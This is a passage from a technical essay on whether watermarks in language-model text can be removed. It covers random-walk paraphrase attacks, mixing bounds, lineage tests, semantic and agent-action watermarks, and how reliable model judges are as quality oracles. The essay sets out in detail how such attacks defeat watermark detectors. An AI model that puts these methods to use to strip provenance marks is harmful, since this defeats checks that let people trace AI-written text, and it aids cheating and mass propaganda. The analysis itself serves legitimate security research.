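The watermark becomes undetectable before the walk mixes because the detector uses much less information than mixing has to destroy. A walk has mixed only when no test can find a trace of the starting text, even if the tester has a copy of it. The green-list detector has no copy and only counts green words. A stronger watermark would make little difference. If the model had chosen the green word in all 200 places, the expected z-score would start at 14.1 and fall below 4 after 252 steps.

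The theorem needs a longer walk than this, however, because it has to cover every possible watermark and an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. A detector that stores a secret random original, like the one with 10,000 bits in the previous section, would find 123 matches at step 291, 3.3 standard deviations more than expected by chance.

How useful is the general bound here? The second eigenvalue is 0.995 and each of the 2^200 texts is equally likely, so with C = 1 and a tolerance of 1% the bound is

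200 × ln(2^200 / 0.01) ≈ 28,600 steps

or about 23 times the true figure. Most of the excess comes from π_min, whose logarithm grows in proportion to the length of the text. As a result, the bound grows with the square of the length, while the true mixing time grows only slightly faster than the length itself. For 2,000 choices, the bound is about 2.8 million steps, but about 15,000 are enough.

Ponde and colleagues give a much tighter bound for texts whose sentences are scored independently. If a text has n sentences and the rewriter accepts each proposed change with probability τ, the distance after k attempts is at most n × e^(−τk/n). With 200 sentences and no rejections, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 1,980 attempts. The number of possible texts matters little because nothing of the original is left once the attacker has replaced every sentence at least once, however many alternatives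 each sentence had.

### The second eigenvalue need not be near zero

Harel-Canada and colleagues say that rapid mixing requires the second-largest eigenvalue to be "sufficiently close to zero", which is a much stronger condition than the attack needs. In the example with 200 choices, the eigenvalue is 0.995, and the walk still mixes in 1,260 steps. An eigenvalue near zero would be strange for a walk made of small edits. In the reversible case with independent choices, it would mean that a single edit removes nearly all trace of the original, but editing one word in 200 leaves the other 199 unchanged.

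Whether the attack is practical depends on how fast the gap shrinks as texts get longer. With n independent choices, the gap is 1/n, so a text twice as long takes a little more than twice as many steps, which an attacker can manage. If the gap halved with every added sentence, the number of steps would double each time, making the attack impractical for long texts.

The quality check and dependence between parts of the text can each make the gap smaller than 1/n. Ponde and colleagues prove that if the attacker accepts every proposed change with the same probability τ, the gap is multiplied by τ. Dependence matters because, for example, if a story names its heroine 40 times, replacing the name once makes the story worse, and the walk may have to pass through many worse versions before it reaches a better one. If the quality check rejects all of them, the set of good answers splits into pieces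 that the walk cannot move between. Ponde and colleagues extend their result to sentences that affect one another weakly, but this extension does not cover cases like the heroine's name.

### The lineage test

Nobody can compute the eigenvalues for real text, so Harel-Canada and colleagues tested for mixing indirectly. Their lineage test starts with two responses to the same prompt. They run a random-walk attack on one of them and save the text at intervals, about ten times per run. They then give a language model both original responses and a saved text, and ask it to identify which original the saved text came from.

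If walks from both originals had come within 1% of the same stationary distribution, no classifier could name the right original more than 51% of the time. A score well above 51% therefore rules out mixing. A score near 50% would be much weaker evidence that the walks had mixed, because a better classifier might still tell which original a text came from.

Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote 30 prompts for stories, essays and news articles of 500 words. The loosest asked for nothing more than a story, and the strictest dictated the characters, the setting and the plot. The responses came to about 650 words on average. The attacks used seven kinds of change:

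| Change at each step | Words edited per step | Steps | Tests | Llama failures | GPT-4o failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random word | 1.8 | 1,000 | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a word where many others would fit | 1.1 | 1,000 | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Refill a span of six tokens | 8.7 | 250 | 720 | 12 | 1 |
| Paraphrase a sentence | 31.3 | 150 | 720 | 38 | 3 |
| Paraphrase several sections at once | 216.0 | 100 | 421 | 2 | 0 |
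| Rewrite the whole text | 138.2 | 100 | 576 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase a sentence, then adjust the rest | 105.2 | 100 | 678 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. It classified each saved text twice, with the originals in opposite order, and had to be right both times. One error on any saved text failed the whole test. Llama passed 98.84% of the 4,555 tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues gave the 53 failed tests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved all but four. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high solved the remaining four.

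Retesting only the first classifier's failures with stronger models can raise the score but never lower it, and a model guessing at random would still pass one text in four. This makes little difference here because the first classifier alone scores far above 51%. It never chose the wrong original in both orders, and when it failed, it nearly always preferred whichever response came first.

The walks clearly had not mixed, but the reason depends on the kind of change. Single-word replacement could not have mixed in 1,000 steps even under ideal conditions. At 1.8 words edited per step, the attacker makes about 1,800 replacements in a text of 650 words. If the replacements fall at random, they miss about 6% of the words, or roughly 40. A walk with 650 independent two-way choices would need about 2,500 such steps to come within 1% of its stationary distribution. The theory therefore predicts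 the perfect score for word replacement at that length, and the score is not evidence that a longer attack would fail.

Sentence paraphrasing is more informative. If a response has about 30 sentences, 150 steps rewrite each of them about five times. If every rewrite were a fresh draw from all the sentences that could fit there, the distance would be at most about 0.2 after 150 steps and far below 0.01 after 500, by Ponde and colleagues' bound for independent parts.

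Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps, using only their strictest prompts so that the two originals would be as similar as possible. Llama-3.1-70B failed 13 of 54 tests, up from about one in 19 in the shorter run of sentence edits. Of those 13 tests, GPT-4o failed three and o3-mini-high none. The longer run and the stricter prompts both made the task harder, and the experiment can't separate their effects, though prompt strictness made no clear difference in the main experiment. The type of text also seems to matter. Of the 18 tests on each type, Llama failed seven on essays, six on stories and none on news articles.

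An example from the paper suggests that a text's points and their order survive even when the attacker has rewritten every sentence many times. After 108 sentence edits, an essay on space exploration had new wording almost throughout but still made the same points in the same order, including a passage on how NASA's Artemis programme might find helium-3 on the Moon as fuel for nuclear fusion. The other original also mentioned Artemis, but as a case of international cooperation. GPT-4o failed to identify which original was the source, a task Harel-Canada and colleagues say a human reader would find trivial.

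The attacker's model had paraphrased each sentence without changing its meaning, so a sentence about helium-3 remained about helium-3 no matter how often the model rewrote it. Ponde and colleagues make this restriction explicit. They sort texts into classes with the same content, and their walk moves freely among the wordings in one class but never leaves it. After such a walk, the wording can be completely independent of the original, but the content is as easy to trace as it was at the start.

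### Traceable text without a watermark

Whether the watermark survives in a text that a reader can still trace depends on where the mark is. The green-list scheme puts it in the choice of words. If a model that doesn't know the key rewrites a sentence from scratch, about half of the new words are green when γ = 0.5, so the mark disappears even if the sentence makes the same point. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' own experiments, about a quarter of the attacks brought the detector's score down to the normal range for unmarked text, although the lineage test could trace every text it examined.

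Lineage classification is also easier than watermark detection. The classifier is given the original response and only has to choose between two candidates. A detector is given only the key and one text, and it must very rarely flag text that the watermarked model didn't write.

Still, the test weakens the case for impossibility. The theorem guarantees erasure only after mixing, so it gives no guarantee for walks like these, and any erasure depends on the particular watermark. A designer could try to put a mark in the same features that let a classifier trace the text. A model might use its key to choose which examples an essay discusses and in what order, and paraphrasing one sentence at a time would leave that choice intact. The theorem also allows the attacker to change the content, but the seven kinds of change do little of this. Replacing words or refilling a short span can alter the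 content only slightly at a time, and most of the larger rewrites are paraphrases.

### What happens when a model rewrites its own text

Other researchers have studied repeated rewriting for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Their experiments have no quality check, so they don't reproduce the attack, but they show how a text changes as a language model repeatedly rewrites it.

A walk made of repeated paraphrases can fall into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences and paragraphs 15 times in a row. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms, so that each version resembled the one two rounds before. Their score for this is one minus the average share of the text that differs between versions two rounds apart, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On sentences, GPT-4o-mini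 scored 0.83, while Llama-3-70B showed a weaker cycle, with a score of 0.60.

The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or four models, and when they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At still higher temperatures, the output became nonsense. Wang and colleagues also used hand-written rules to edit 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

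A perfect two-step cycle would violate the theorem's assumption of aperiodicity. The more serious problem for the attack is that the model keeps returning to a few wordings of the same content. The final text then comes from a tiny part of the set of good answers that depends on where the walk began.

The experiment probably overstates the danger, because it removed much of the randomness an attacker would use. In each round, the model produced ten paraphrases, and Wang and colleagues kept the most probable one. When they picked one at random instead, the cycles weakened and the text lost little meaning.

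*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of choosing the next token. Four models rephrased the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news stories, each for 50 rounds, with every round starting from the previous output. When the model always chose the most probable token, the chain usually settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds. One model, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the model drew its tokens at random, it kept producing new sentences for much longer.

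Longer texts recurred less often. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs with random sampling, an exact repeat of a full paragraph was uncommon within 50 rounds, though individual sentences often recurred. But new wording doesn't prove mixing, because a chain could produce a different paragraph every round that is still about helium-3.

Geng and colleagues also state that if the same rewriting process runs on two different starting texts, further rewriting never makes the distributions of the results easier to tell apart, by a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An attacker therefore doesn't have to worry that more rewriting will restore lost information about the origin. But some information may remain however long the rewriting continues. Geng and colleagues note that the distributions converge to a single one only if all chains end up in the same set of texts and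 don't cycle, and neither condition is certain for a language model.

Looser instructions seem to help remove traces of a text's origin. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 model calls, with five chains for each combination of text, task and model. Depending on the task, each call asked the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line for each property to predict its final value from its initial value. A slope of 1 means that differences between the starting texts persist in full, and a slope of 0 means that the line shows no trace of them.

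The dependence on the starting text was strongest for rephrasing, weaker for taking inspiration and weakest for continuing. Even after 50 rounds of rephrasing, the initial spread of positivity values remained largely intact. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, a higher temperature weakened the dependence for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing, where the model already had the most freedom.

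These four numbers measure very little of a text. Two stories can end up equally long and cheerful while one is about a shipwreck and the other about a wedding, so a slope of 0 doesn't establish mixing. Still, the order of the three tasks agrees with the lineage test, in which edits that mostly preserved meaning left the origin easy to trace. An attacker who needs only some good answer to the prompt could ask for looser rewrites than a paraphrase. Each rewrite would move the text further from its original but would also be more likely to stop answering the prompt, and Perez and colleagues did not check whether the later texts were any good.

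## For which tasks does the argument fail?

The endpoint of a long walk becomes nearly independent of its starting point only if small changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and whether they can depends on the task.

### Prompts with one good answer

A request to solve a system of linear equations and present the solution in a fixed format has only one good answer, so any change to that answer makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues concede that no perturbation oracle exists for such a prompt, but say that no watermark is possible either. In slides from March 2025, they similarly contrast asking who the US president is with asking for suggestions on research.

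The theorem still applies when the equations allow only one answer. A P that returns the text unchanged half the time meets the definition, and a graph with one point is irreducible and aperiodic. The equations fix the answer before the operator draws the key, so the text carries no watermark, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos. The attack therefore succeeds when the attacker submits the text as received.

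The same reasoning gives a minimum number of good answers that a prompt must have for any watermark to be reliable. If a prompt has N good answers and the model always gives one of them, the chance that the detector flags any of the N is at most N × ε_pos. With the green-list detector's false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, a prompt with 100 good answers can carry a detectable mark at most 0.3% of the time. A reliable mark requires at least 33,000 good answers, or about 15 independent two-way choices.

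Translation and summarisation fall in between. A single translated sentence may have only a few good versions, but ten sentences with three versions each allow 59,049 combinations. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) proposes a watermark for such tasks that works with whole sentences instead of tokens.

### Does the watermark's freedom also serve the attacker?

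Zhang and colleagues reason from the one-answer case that a watermark needs a large set of good answers from which the key can select a small part, so they expect their assumption to hold wherever watermarking is feasible. Edelman and colleagues say that the "richness" of this set corresponds to the mixing of the walk. But the walk also needs paths between the good answers, which a watermark does not require.

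Whether a random walk can remove a watermark depends on the task, even when the scheme is the same. In one simple scheme, the operator uses the key to select one in 1,000 of all possible texts, and has the model write independent answers until one of them is in the selection. This takes about 1,000 attempts and gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. Almost any edit to ordinary prose would remove the mark. The scheme works just as well for a task in which every edit ruins the answer, but a random walk could not remove the mark there.

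Ordinary generation doesn't need paths between finished answers either. A language model writes from left to right, so it passes through unfinished texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues make the same point about people, who go through partial words and half-formed sentences on the way to a good text.

### The hash thought experiment

Zhang and colleagues also argue that better models help attackers more than defenders. They illustrate this with a thought experiment inspired by a 1985 result of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, but stress that their actual attack works differently.

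Suppose a prompt has N good answers. The attacker adds the condition that the answer's hash, a number up to 2^256, must be smaller than 2^256/N. Each answer passes with probability 1/N, so on average one good answer passes. A model that follows the longer prompt can't embed a watermark by choosing between good answers, and its answer is also a good answer to the original prompt. The attacker can find N by binary search. If a condition fails, the attacker can get a new one by adding random text, called a salt, to the answer before hashing.

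The number of passing answers averages one but varies; for large N, none passes 37% of the time, exactly one passes 37% of the time, and two or more pass 26% of the time. Even so, the watermark can rarely succeed, because the expected number of answers that both pass and trigger the detector is at most N × 1/N × ε_pos = ε_pos. At least one answer passes 63% of the time, so when one does, the model can return a flagged answer with probability at most ε_pos / 0.63 ≈ 1.6 × ε_pos.

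Zhang and colleagues note that the models of 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that can run code can evaluate them, but to meet the condition it must still find a text whose hash is small enough. If the hash behaves like a random function, even a very capable model can only use trial and error, which takes about N tries. The text with 200 two-way word choices has N = 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, good versions. A machine that tried 10^21 of them per second would need about 5 × 10^31 years. The attacker could loosen the condition to allow about 300 good answers and still keep the chance of detection below 1%, but the search would be only 300 times shorter.

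Zhang and colleagues allow the hash to be simple, and some simple conditions are easy to meet. Suppose each of the 200 choices is a bit, such as 0 for "big" and 1 for "large". Valiant and Vazirani used parity conditions, each of which fixes whether the number of 1s in a random set of places is odd or even. Each condition halves the number of texts that qualify, so 200 conditions leave one on average. Together they form 200 linear equations, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. The solution is unique about 29% of the time, and otherwise the attacker draws new conditions.

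This works because the attacker knows all 200 places and knows that both words are fine in each. The same attacker could erase the watermark more simply, by choosing between the two words at random in each place. For real text nobody has such a list, and the model would have to satisfy the parity conditions while writing well. The thought experiment therefore gives a practical attack mainly where a simpler one exists.

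### Good answers that are far apart

The thought experiment also suggests an objection to the theorem. An attacker who has one answer with a small hash can't easily find another, because almost any change to the text gives it a large hash. This doesn't affect the theorem when only one answer meets the condition, since that answer can't carry a watermark. But a looser condition could allow enough answers for a watermark while leaving them so sparse that a random walk would rarely get from one to another.

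Suppose an answer to the 200-choice prompt is valid only if its hash starts with 40 zero bits. About 2^160 of the 2^200 texts are valid, which is far more than a watermark needs. A changed text is valid with probability 2^−40, or about one in 10^12. Each text has only 200 neighbours that differ from it in one word, so almost every valid text has no valid neighbour, and the graph is not irreducible. Even among all the texts that differ from a valid text in up to six words, the expected number of valid ones is below 0.1.

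The attacker can restore irreducibility by using a P that chooses all 200 words afresh. Any valid text can then lead to any other, and a single accepted change mixes the walk completely. The theorem holds with ε_pert = 2^−40, but the attacker needs about 10^12 calls to P. The fastest kind of change that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested took a tenth of a second, and at that speed the attack would take about 3,500 years.

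These figures depend on how the attacker makes the changes. A program that swaps words from a ready-made list and checks a billion hashes per second would finish in about 18 minutes. With 80 zero bits instead of 40, it would need 38 million years. But each of the operator's attempts has the same chance of success as the attacker's, so without a shortcut the operator would need as much computation to write one valid answer as the attacker needs to replace it.

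The watermark has an advantage only if the operator can do something the attacker can't, such as compute a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can sign a text, but anyone can check the signature. Suppose the task is to write a press release that carries a company's valid signature, and only the watermarked model can use the private key. The operator can put a green-list mark in the wording and then sign the result. Many valid releases exist, but an attacker who changes one word can't produce a valid signature for the new text, and asking the model again only yields more marked releases.

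If the signature scheme is secure, this watermark is strong for this task. No efficient P exists, so the watermark doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does refute the general claim that the freedom a watermark relies on always helps the attacker. The watermark is also pointless, since the signature already shows where the text came from. Zhang and colleagues mention cryptography as another way to establish the origin of data.

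Everyday tasks are rarely so extreme. In a filled crossword, most letters belong to two words, so changing one letter nearly always spoils the grid, but someone with a crossword program can refill a corner. Changing one symbol at random often breaks software, but renaming a variable throughout is harmless. Since the theorem assumes an irreducible graph for every prompt, a single task with scattered good answers violates its assumptions as stated. However, the proof works one prompt at a time, so the result can still hold for prompts whose good answers the attacker can connect.

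### Islands of good stories

Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that even ordinary stories form a connected graph. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. A walk from one to the other would have to pass through mixtures of the two, many of them incoherent. If the quality check rejects those mixtures, the two stories are on separate "islands" that the walk can't move between.

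This suspicion is plausible, but Harel-Canada and colleagues did not measure connectivity directly. A path could also connect the two stories without blending them. The attacker could cut *Star Wars* down to a simple tale of a young hero and an old mentor who set out against a dark lord, then build that tale up into the other story. This path exists only if the simple tale passes the quality check.

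Zhang and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they note that some good answers may be disconnected from the rest because the model would almost never write them. They propose weighting each answer by the model's probability of producing it, so that these answers hardly count. The weighting doesn't help when good stories fall into two disconnected groups and the model might well write stories from either.

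Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest two ways to reconnect the graph. One is to let quality fall temporarily, as long as the walk doesn't get stuck among poor texts. The attacker could run the walk with a lower threshold, check the text after each mixing time, and keep the first one that meets the original threshold. If the attacker fixes both thresholds in advance, that text is nearly independent of the key. But poor texts probably outnumber good ones. If texts become ten times rarer with each 0.1 increase in quality, and the attacker lowers the threshold by 0.3, only about one text in 1,000 will meet the original threshold, so the attack will take about 1,000 mixing times.

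The other remedy is to make larger changes that take the whole text into account, and Harel-Canada and colleagues designed the change that paraphrases one sentence and then adjusts the rest to do this. Of these changes, 54% passed their quality model's check, compared with 36% and 42% for the two other methods that rework large parts of the text. No change passed for 3% of prompts, compared with 12% for each of the other two methods. When the changes were to single words, short spans or single sentences, between 67% and 82% passed, and every prompt had at least one change that passed.

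Larger changes thus risk more rejections, though the follow-up adjustment seems to help. Neither figure shows whether islands exist. An overly strict quality model could reject every change even on a connected graph, while small changes could pass easily and never leave an island. The lineage test could still trace every text the two-step method produced, so there is no sign that the method carried a walk to an unrelated story.

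### When one island is enough

If the random walk mixes within the connected set of good answers where it starts, and most texts in that set are unmarked, it will probably end at an unmarked text. The attacker therefore doesn't have to visit every good answer. For example, a story can stay recognisably *Star Wars* while almost all its wording changes.

The argument about rounding quality to coarse grades also works for islands. If the attacker fixes the quality threshold in advance and the graph has m islands, the detector flags the final text with probability at most m × ε_pos plus the mixing error, even if the key determines which island the marked answer is on. If the model's choice of island doesn't depend on the key, the bound is ε_pos plus the mixing error.

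With ε_pos at 3 in 100,000, 100 islands raise the limit only to 0.3%. The choice of island can reliably protect a watermark only if there are at least 33,000 islands, which is also the minimum number of good answers. The same rule covers the cases with one answer and with scattered answers, because each island in those cases is a single text.

Stories could easily have more than 33,000 islands, so the bound does not support a theorem about all possible watermarks. The islands are less of a problem for attacks on word-based watermarks, whose detectors mostly measure choices that vary within an island. Some trace of the watermark may remain after the walk. Suppose a scheme uses the same green list throughout a text, and the model favours a heroine whose name is on that list. If the name appears 40 times in a text of 650 tokens and the walk randomises everything else, the expected z-score is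 about 1.6, well below the threshold of 4.

### Marks in plot, meaning and action

A designer could put the watermark in the choice of island. Suppose a story involves 20 independent two-way plot decisions, such as whether the mentor dies. The key assigns a preferred option to each decision, the model follows all 20, and the detector flags any story with at least 19 preferred options. An unrelated story would be flagged with probability 21/2^20, or about 2 in 100,000. Rewording the story would not remove the mark if the detector can reliably identify the plot decisions.

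However, Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that the random-walk attack, unlike paraphrasing attacks, may change the meaning of a text. If the plot decisions are independent, the attacker can remove the mark by reversing two of them. The mark is safer if the decisions depend on one another, so that reversing only one ruins the story, but this dependence also reduces the number of good plots. If the 20 decisions only make sense in pairs, there are 2^10 = 1,024 good plots, too few for a reliable mark. A longer story could have both dependent decisions and many good plots. With 100 decisions that must change in groups of five, there are still about a million good plots, and the attacker has to rewrite five parts of the story together.

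Several published schemes put the mark in the meaning of individual sentences. SemStamp, as *SoK* (2024) describes it, sorts possible sentences into regions by meaning and has the model regenerate each sentence until it falls into a permitted region. According to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), a rewrite that keeps a sentence's content usually shifts its meaning too little to remove such a mark. *SAMark* (2026) bases the permitted region for each sentence only on that sentence's own meaning, so that the mark can also survive sentence reordering.

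These schemes mainly defend against paraphrasing. *SemField* (2026) describes semantic watermarks as choices among related ways of expressing something, which is much narrower than the choice of a plot. The paper on sub-sentence units measures the quality of a rewrite by how much content it preserves. An attacker who replaces an essay's arguments with different but equally good ones fails by that measure but succeeds by Zhang and colleagues' measure. If the new sentences are unrelated to the key, they should fall into permitted regions only at the rate expected by chance.

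A watermark can also be placed in the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *AgentMark* (2026) puts the mark in the agent's choice of what to do next, such as which tool to use, without changing the wording. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the pattern of successive actions. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) criticises both schemes for tying the mark to the exact label of each action, which makes it vulnerable to paraphrase, and proposes a version meant to withstand paraphrasing.

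The argument that the attacker has the same freedom as the model can also fail for watermarks in an agent's actions. An agent planning a trip may be free to look up either flights or hotels first, but an attacker who must submit an accurate record of its actions can't change the order afterward. The theorem does not cover this case, because its quality function takes only the prompt and the response as inputs, while the accuracy of the record depends on what the agent did. If the record only has to be plausible, the attacker can still rearrange the steps.

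## Can an attacker tell whether a changed output is still good?

The random walk stays among good answers only if the attacker can recognise them. The theorem assumes the attacker has an exact quality oracle. A real attacker needs a substitute, usually another language model, and every substitute makes mistakes.

### The case for easy checking

Zhang and colleagues argue that verifying a good output is easier than producing one, or at least no harder, though they say they have no formal proof. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In his talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, coauthor Boaz Barak says that a model that can write the student's essay can also rate it, so the student can ask the watermarked model for a grade.

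Edelman and colleagues argue that the operator could not effectively watermark the grades too, because a watermark needs output with many possible values, and a grade can be a yes, a no or a single number. With two possible replies and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the limit from the previous section, N × ε_pos, means the detector can flag a reply at most 0.006% of the time.

That argument covers a watermark in the reply, but the operator could also bias the grading. If the model gave slightly higher grades to text that carries its own mark, the attacker would tend to reject changes that remove the mark. The set of acceptable texts would also depend on the key, which the theorem excludes by fixing Q in advance. An attacker can avoid this by getting grades from someone else's model, which must be able to judge the essay but doesn't need to be able to write it.

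Zhang and colleagues did roughly this. They judged outputs mainly with a small reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers to predict how much people will like a new one. It sometimes missed simple faults such as repetition, wrong capitals and incoherent phrases, so they added a second check, either a grammar-correction tool or OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

To measure the results, they used the stronger GPT-4, which they kept out of the attack so that the walk could not exploit its weaknesses. GPT-4 tended to pick whichever of two texts came first, so they showed it each pair in both orders. Averaging the two answers cancels this bias but can also hide a real difference. If GPT-4 picks the text shown first both times, the result is a tie, whether the texts are equally good or one is better by too little to overcome the bias.

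### The Sandcastles benchmark

Harel-Canada and colleagues built a benchmark called Sandcastles to test how well models can serve as the quality oracle. They took 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated watermarked answers, and changed each answer up to 20 times in a row. After the 1st, 10th and 20th change, annotators compared the text with the original, without knowing which was which. In 795 comparisons, annotators preferred the original 441 times and the changed text 13 times, and judged the other 341 to be ties.

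Harel-Canada and colleagues counted ties and improvements as preserved quality. They used 556 comparisons for training and 239 for testing. In the test comparisons, 104 changes preserved quality and 135 did not.

A judge's precision is the share of its approvals that are right, and its recall is the share of good changes that it approves. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

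F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best judge was a GPT-4o model that Harel-Canada and colleagues fine-tuned on the training comparisons. It approved 102 changes, of which 76 were good, giving a precision of 74.5%, a recall of 73.1% and an F1 of 73.8%. The published overall F1 of 77.4% is consistent with an average of the 73.8% and the F1 for recognising bad changes, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. The judge was wrong in 54 of the 239 cases (23%), compared with 44% for a judge that rejected every change.

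The table compares it with three reward models. The counts were calculated backwards from the published scores and match them to two decimal places.

| Judge | Good changes approved (of 104) | Bad changes approved (of 135) | Precision | Overall F1 | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 76 | 26 | 74.5% | 77.4% | – |
| InternLM | 67 | 35 | 65.7% | 69.8% | 90.6 |
| INFORM | 21 | 11 | 65.6% | 54.4% | 95.1 |
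| Skywork | 104 | 135 | 43.5% | 26.4% | 94.3 |

INFORM and Skywork scored higher than InternLM on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. On Sandcastles, INFORM rejected four out of five good changes, and Skywork approved all 239 changes in the test. But a reward model only gives a score, and someone has to decide how far a text's score may fall below the original's before the text counts as worse. Skywork's cut-off may have been badly placed, and a stricter one might have given a much better result. A high RewardBench ranking didn't guarantee a good judge here, but the test doesn't establish that these models can't tell good edits from bad ones.

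The benchmark also tested Barak's suggestion directly, because one of the judges was Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Harel-Canada and colleagues had watermarked. The model's performance depended heavily on how it was asked. When it had to rank the changed text above the original in both orders, its overall F1 was only 37.1%. This question suited the task poorly because annotators preferred the changed text in only one of the 239 test cases. When the prompt explained that one text was a modification of the other and asked whether it was just as good, precision rose to 84.6%, the highest of any judge. But the overall F1 was only 66.9%, so the model probably rejected more than half of the good changes. Fine-tuning a version that also saw a list of the edits raised the overall F1 to 76.9%, almost matching GPT-4o.

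### What the labels measure

The annotators were several of the paper's co-authors, so the benchmark measures agreement with the taste of a few people from one research group. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be cases where other readers would disagree with the label. In a small test described in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. Research reports are harder to compare than an answer and its edited copy, but a judge probably can't get a perfect score on Sandcastles either.

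Counting ties as preserved quality fits the theorem's definition of success. It also means that in 341 of the 354 "preserved" cases, the annotator saw no clear difference. A small loss that the annotator overlooked counts as a success, while a slight preference for the original counts as a failure, even though the looser definition of an attack would allow it. The labels don't record how much worse a text was, so if a judge approves 26 bad changes, the losses it missed may be trivial or serious.

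Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that language models may find checking harder than generating. Training rewards these models for plausible continuations, and their training text is mostly finished work, with few drafts that show what an editor corrected and why. This may be true, but the benchmark measures only judging, not writing, so it doesn't show which is harder. Checking also gets harder as the differences that matter get smaller. Most teachers can tell an excellent essay from a poor one, but noticing that one of two nearly identical essays is slightly worse may be harder than writing either.

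### How mistakes add up

An attack involves hundreds of judgements, so even rare mistakes matter. Suppose each accepted change carries an independent 1% chance of damage that the judge misses and no later change repairs. After 200 accepted changes, 0.99^200, or about 13%, of the texts would be undamaged. To keep 90% undamaged, the attacker would need to reduce the risk to about 0.05% per change.

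This calculation can be much too pessimistic. About a third of InternLM's approvals on the benchmark were wrong. If each wrong approval meant new, independent damage, fewer than 2% of texts would keep their quality through ten accepted changes. But after 150 steps of sentence paraphrasing with InternLM as the judge, human reviewers found that 48% of the texts were still as good as the originals. A constant 0.5% risk of damage per step would give the same result. The benchmark labels compare each text with the original, so a text that was already worse at step 10 counts as a failure again at step 20 even if nothing new went wrong.

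The attack compares each candidate with the original, which also limits gradual decline. Suppose a judge can't notice a loss of less than 0.01 on the quality scale. If the attacker compared each candidate with the previous version, 50 changes could each go unnoticed yet together lower quality by almost 0.5. When the comparison is with the original, the judge can notice the decline once the total reaches 0.01.

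Step-by-step comparison can also fail if the judge's preferences are non-transitive. The judge may prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C, so it could approve every change and still rate the final text below the original. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large collection of human preferences between long answers, shows that language models' judgements can be non-transitive in this way.

A fixed reference also gives the judge another chance to detect damage it has missed, because the next candidate usually contains the same fault. However, the attack keeps the damaged text until a candidate passes, rather than going back to an earlier version, so the walk may stall until a change happens to repair the fault. A second look also helps only if the judge's mistakes vary, since a judge that never detects plot contradictions will miss the same one every time.

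Such blind spots become a bigger problem as the walk mixes. A judge whose errors are consistent in effect has its own quality function, and the walk spreads over every text it approves. Suppose that bad texts within reach outnumber good ones by 1,000 to one, and that the judge approves 90% of the good texts but only 1% of the bad ones. Then about 11 bad texts pass for every good one. If the walk is equally likely to end at any approved text, it ends at a good one only about 8% of the time, even though the attacker compared every candidate with the original. A shorter walk is safer because it starts from a good text and has less time to reach the judge's blind spots, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it because the guarantee requires mixing.

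Short tests may be a poor guide to long attacks. The fine-tuned Llama judge had a higher F1 than InternLM on Sandcastles, where no text had more than 20 changes. In the 150-step attack, human reviewers found that quality was preserved in 40% of the texts produced with the Llama judge, compared with 48% for InternLM. Harel-Canada and colleagues estimate an 85% probability that InternLM is the better judge for such attacks. They suspect that the list of edits given to the Llama judge became too long and confusing.

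### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

If the judge wrongly approves some changes, the attacker can still remove the watermark but may end up with a bad essay. The theorem still holds with the judge's score in place of Q, as long as the judge's decisions don't depend on the key.

A student can then read the result and try again if it is bad. If 48% of attacks succeed and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 86% of the time. A propagandist who wants thousands of articles can't check them all as easily.

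Wrong refusals preserve quality but can keep the watermark in place. If they occur at random, they only slow the attack. InternLM refused 37 of the 104 good changes, so at that rate an attacker would need about 1.6 times as many proposals. Refusals that follow a pattern can stop the walk from reaching some outputs. For example, if a judge refuses every new ending to a story, the attacker can't change the ending or remove any part of the watermark that depends on it.

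A stricter cut-off makes the judge approve fewer bad texts but refuse more good ones. This often helps the attacker, because another proposal can make up for a random refusal, whereas a wrong approval moves the walk to a bad text. It stops helping when the cut-off is so strict that the walk can no longer reach large parts of the graph.

### Do newer models judge writing better?

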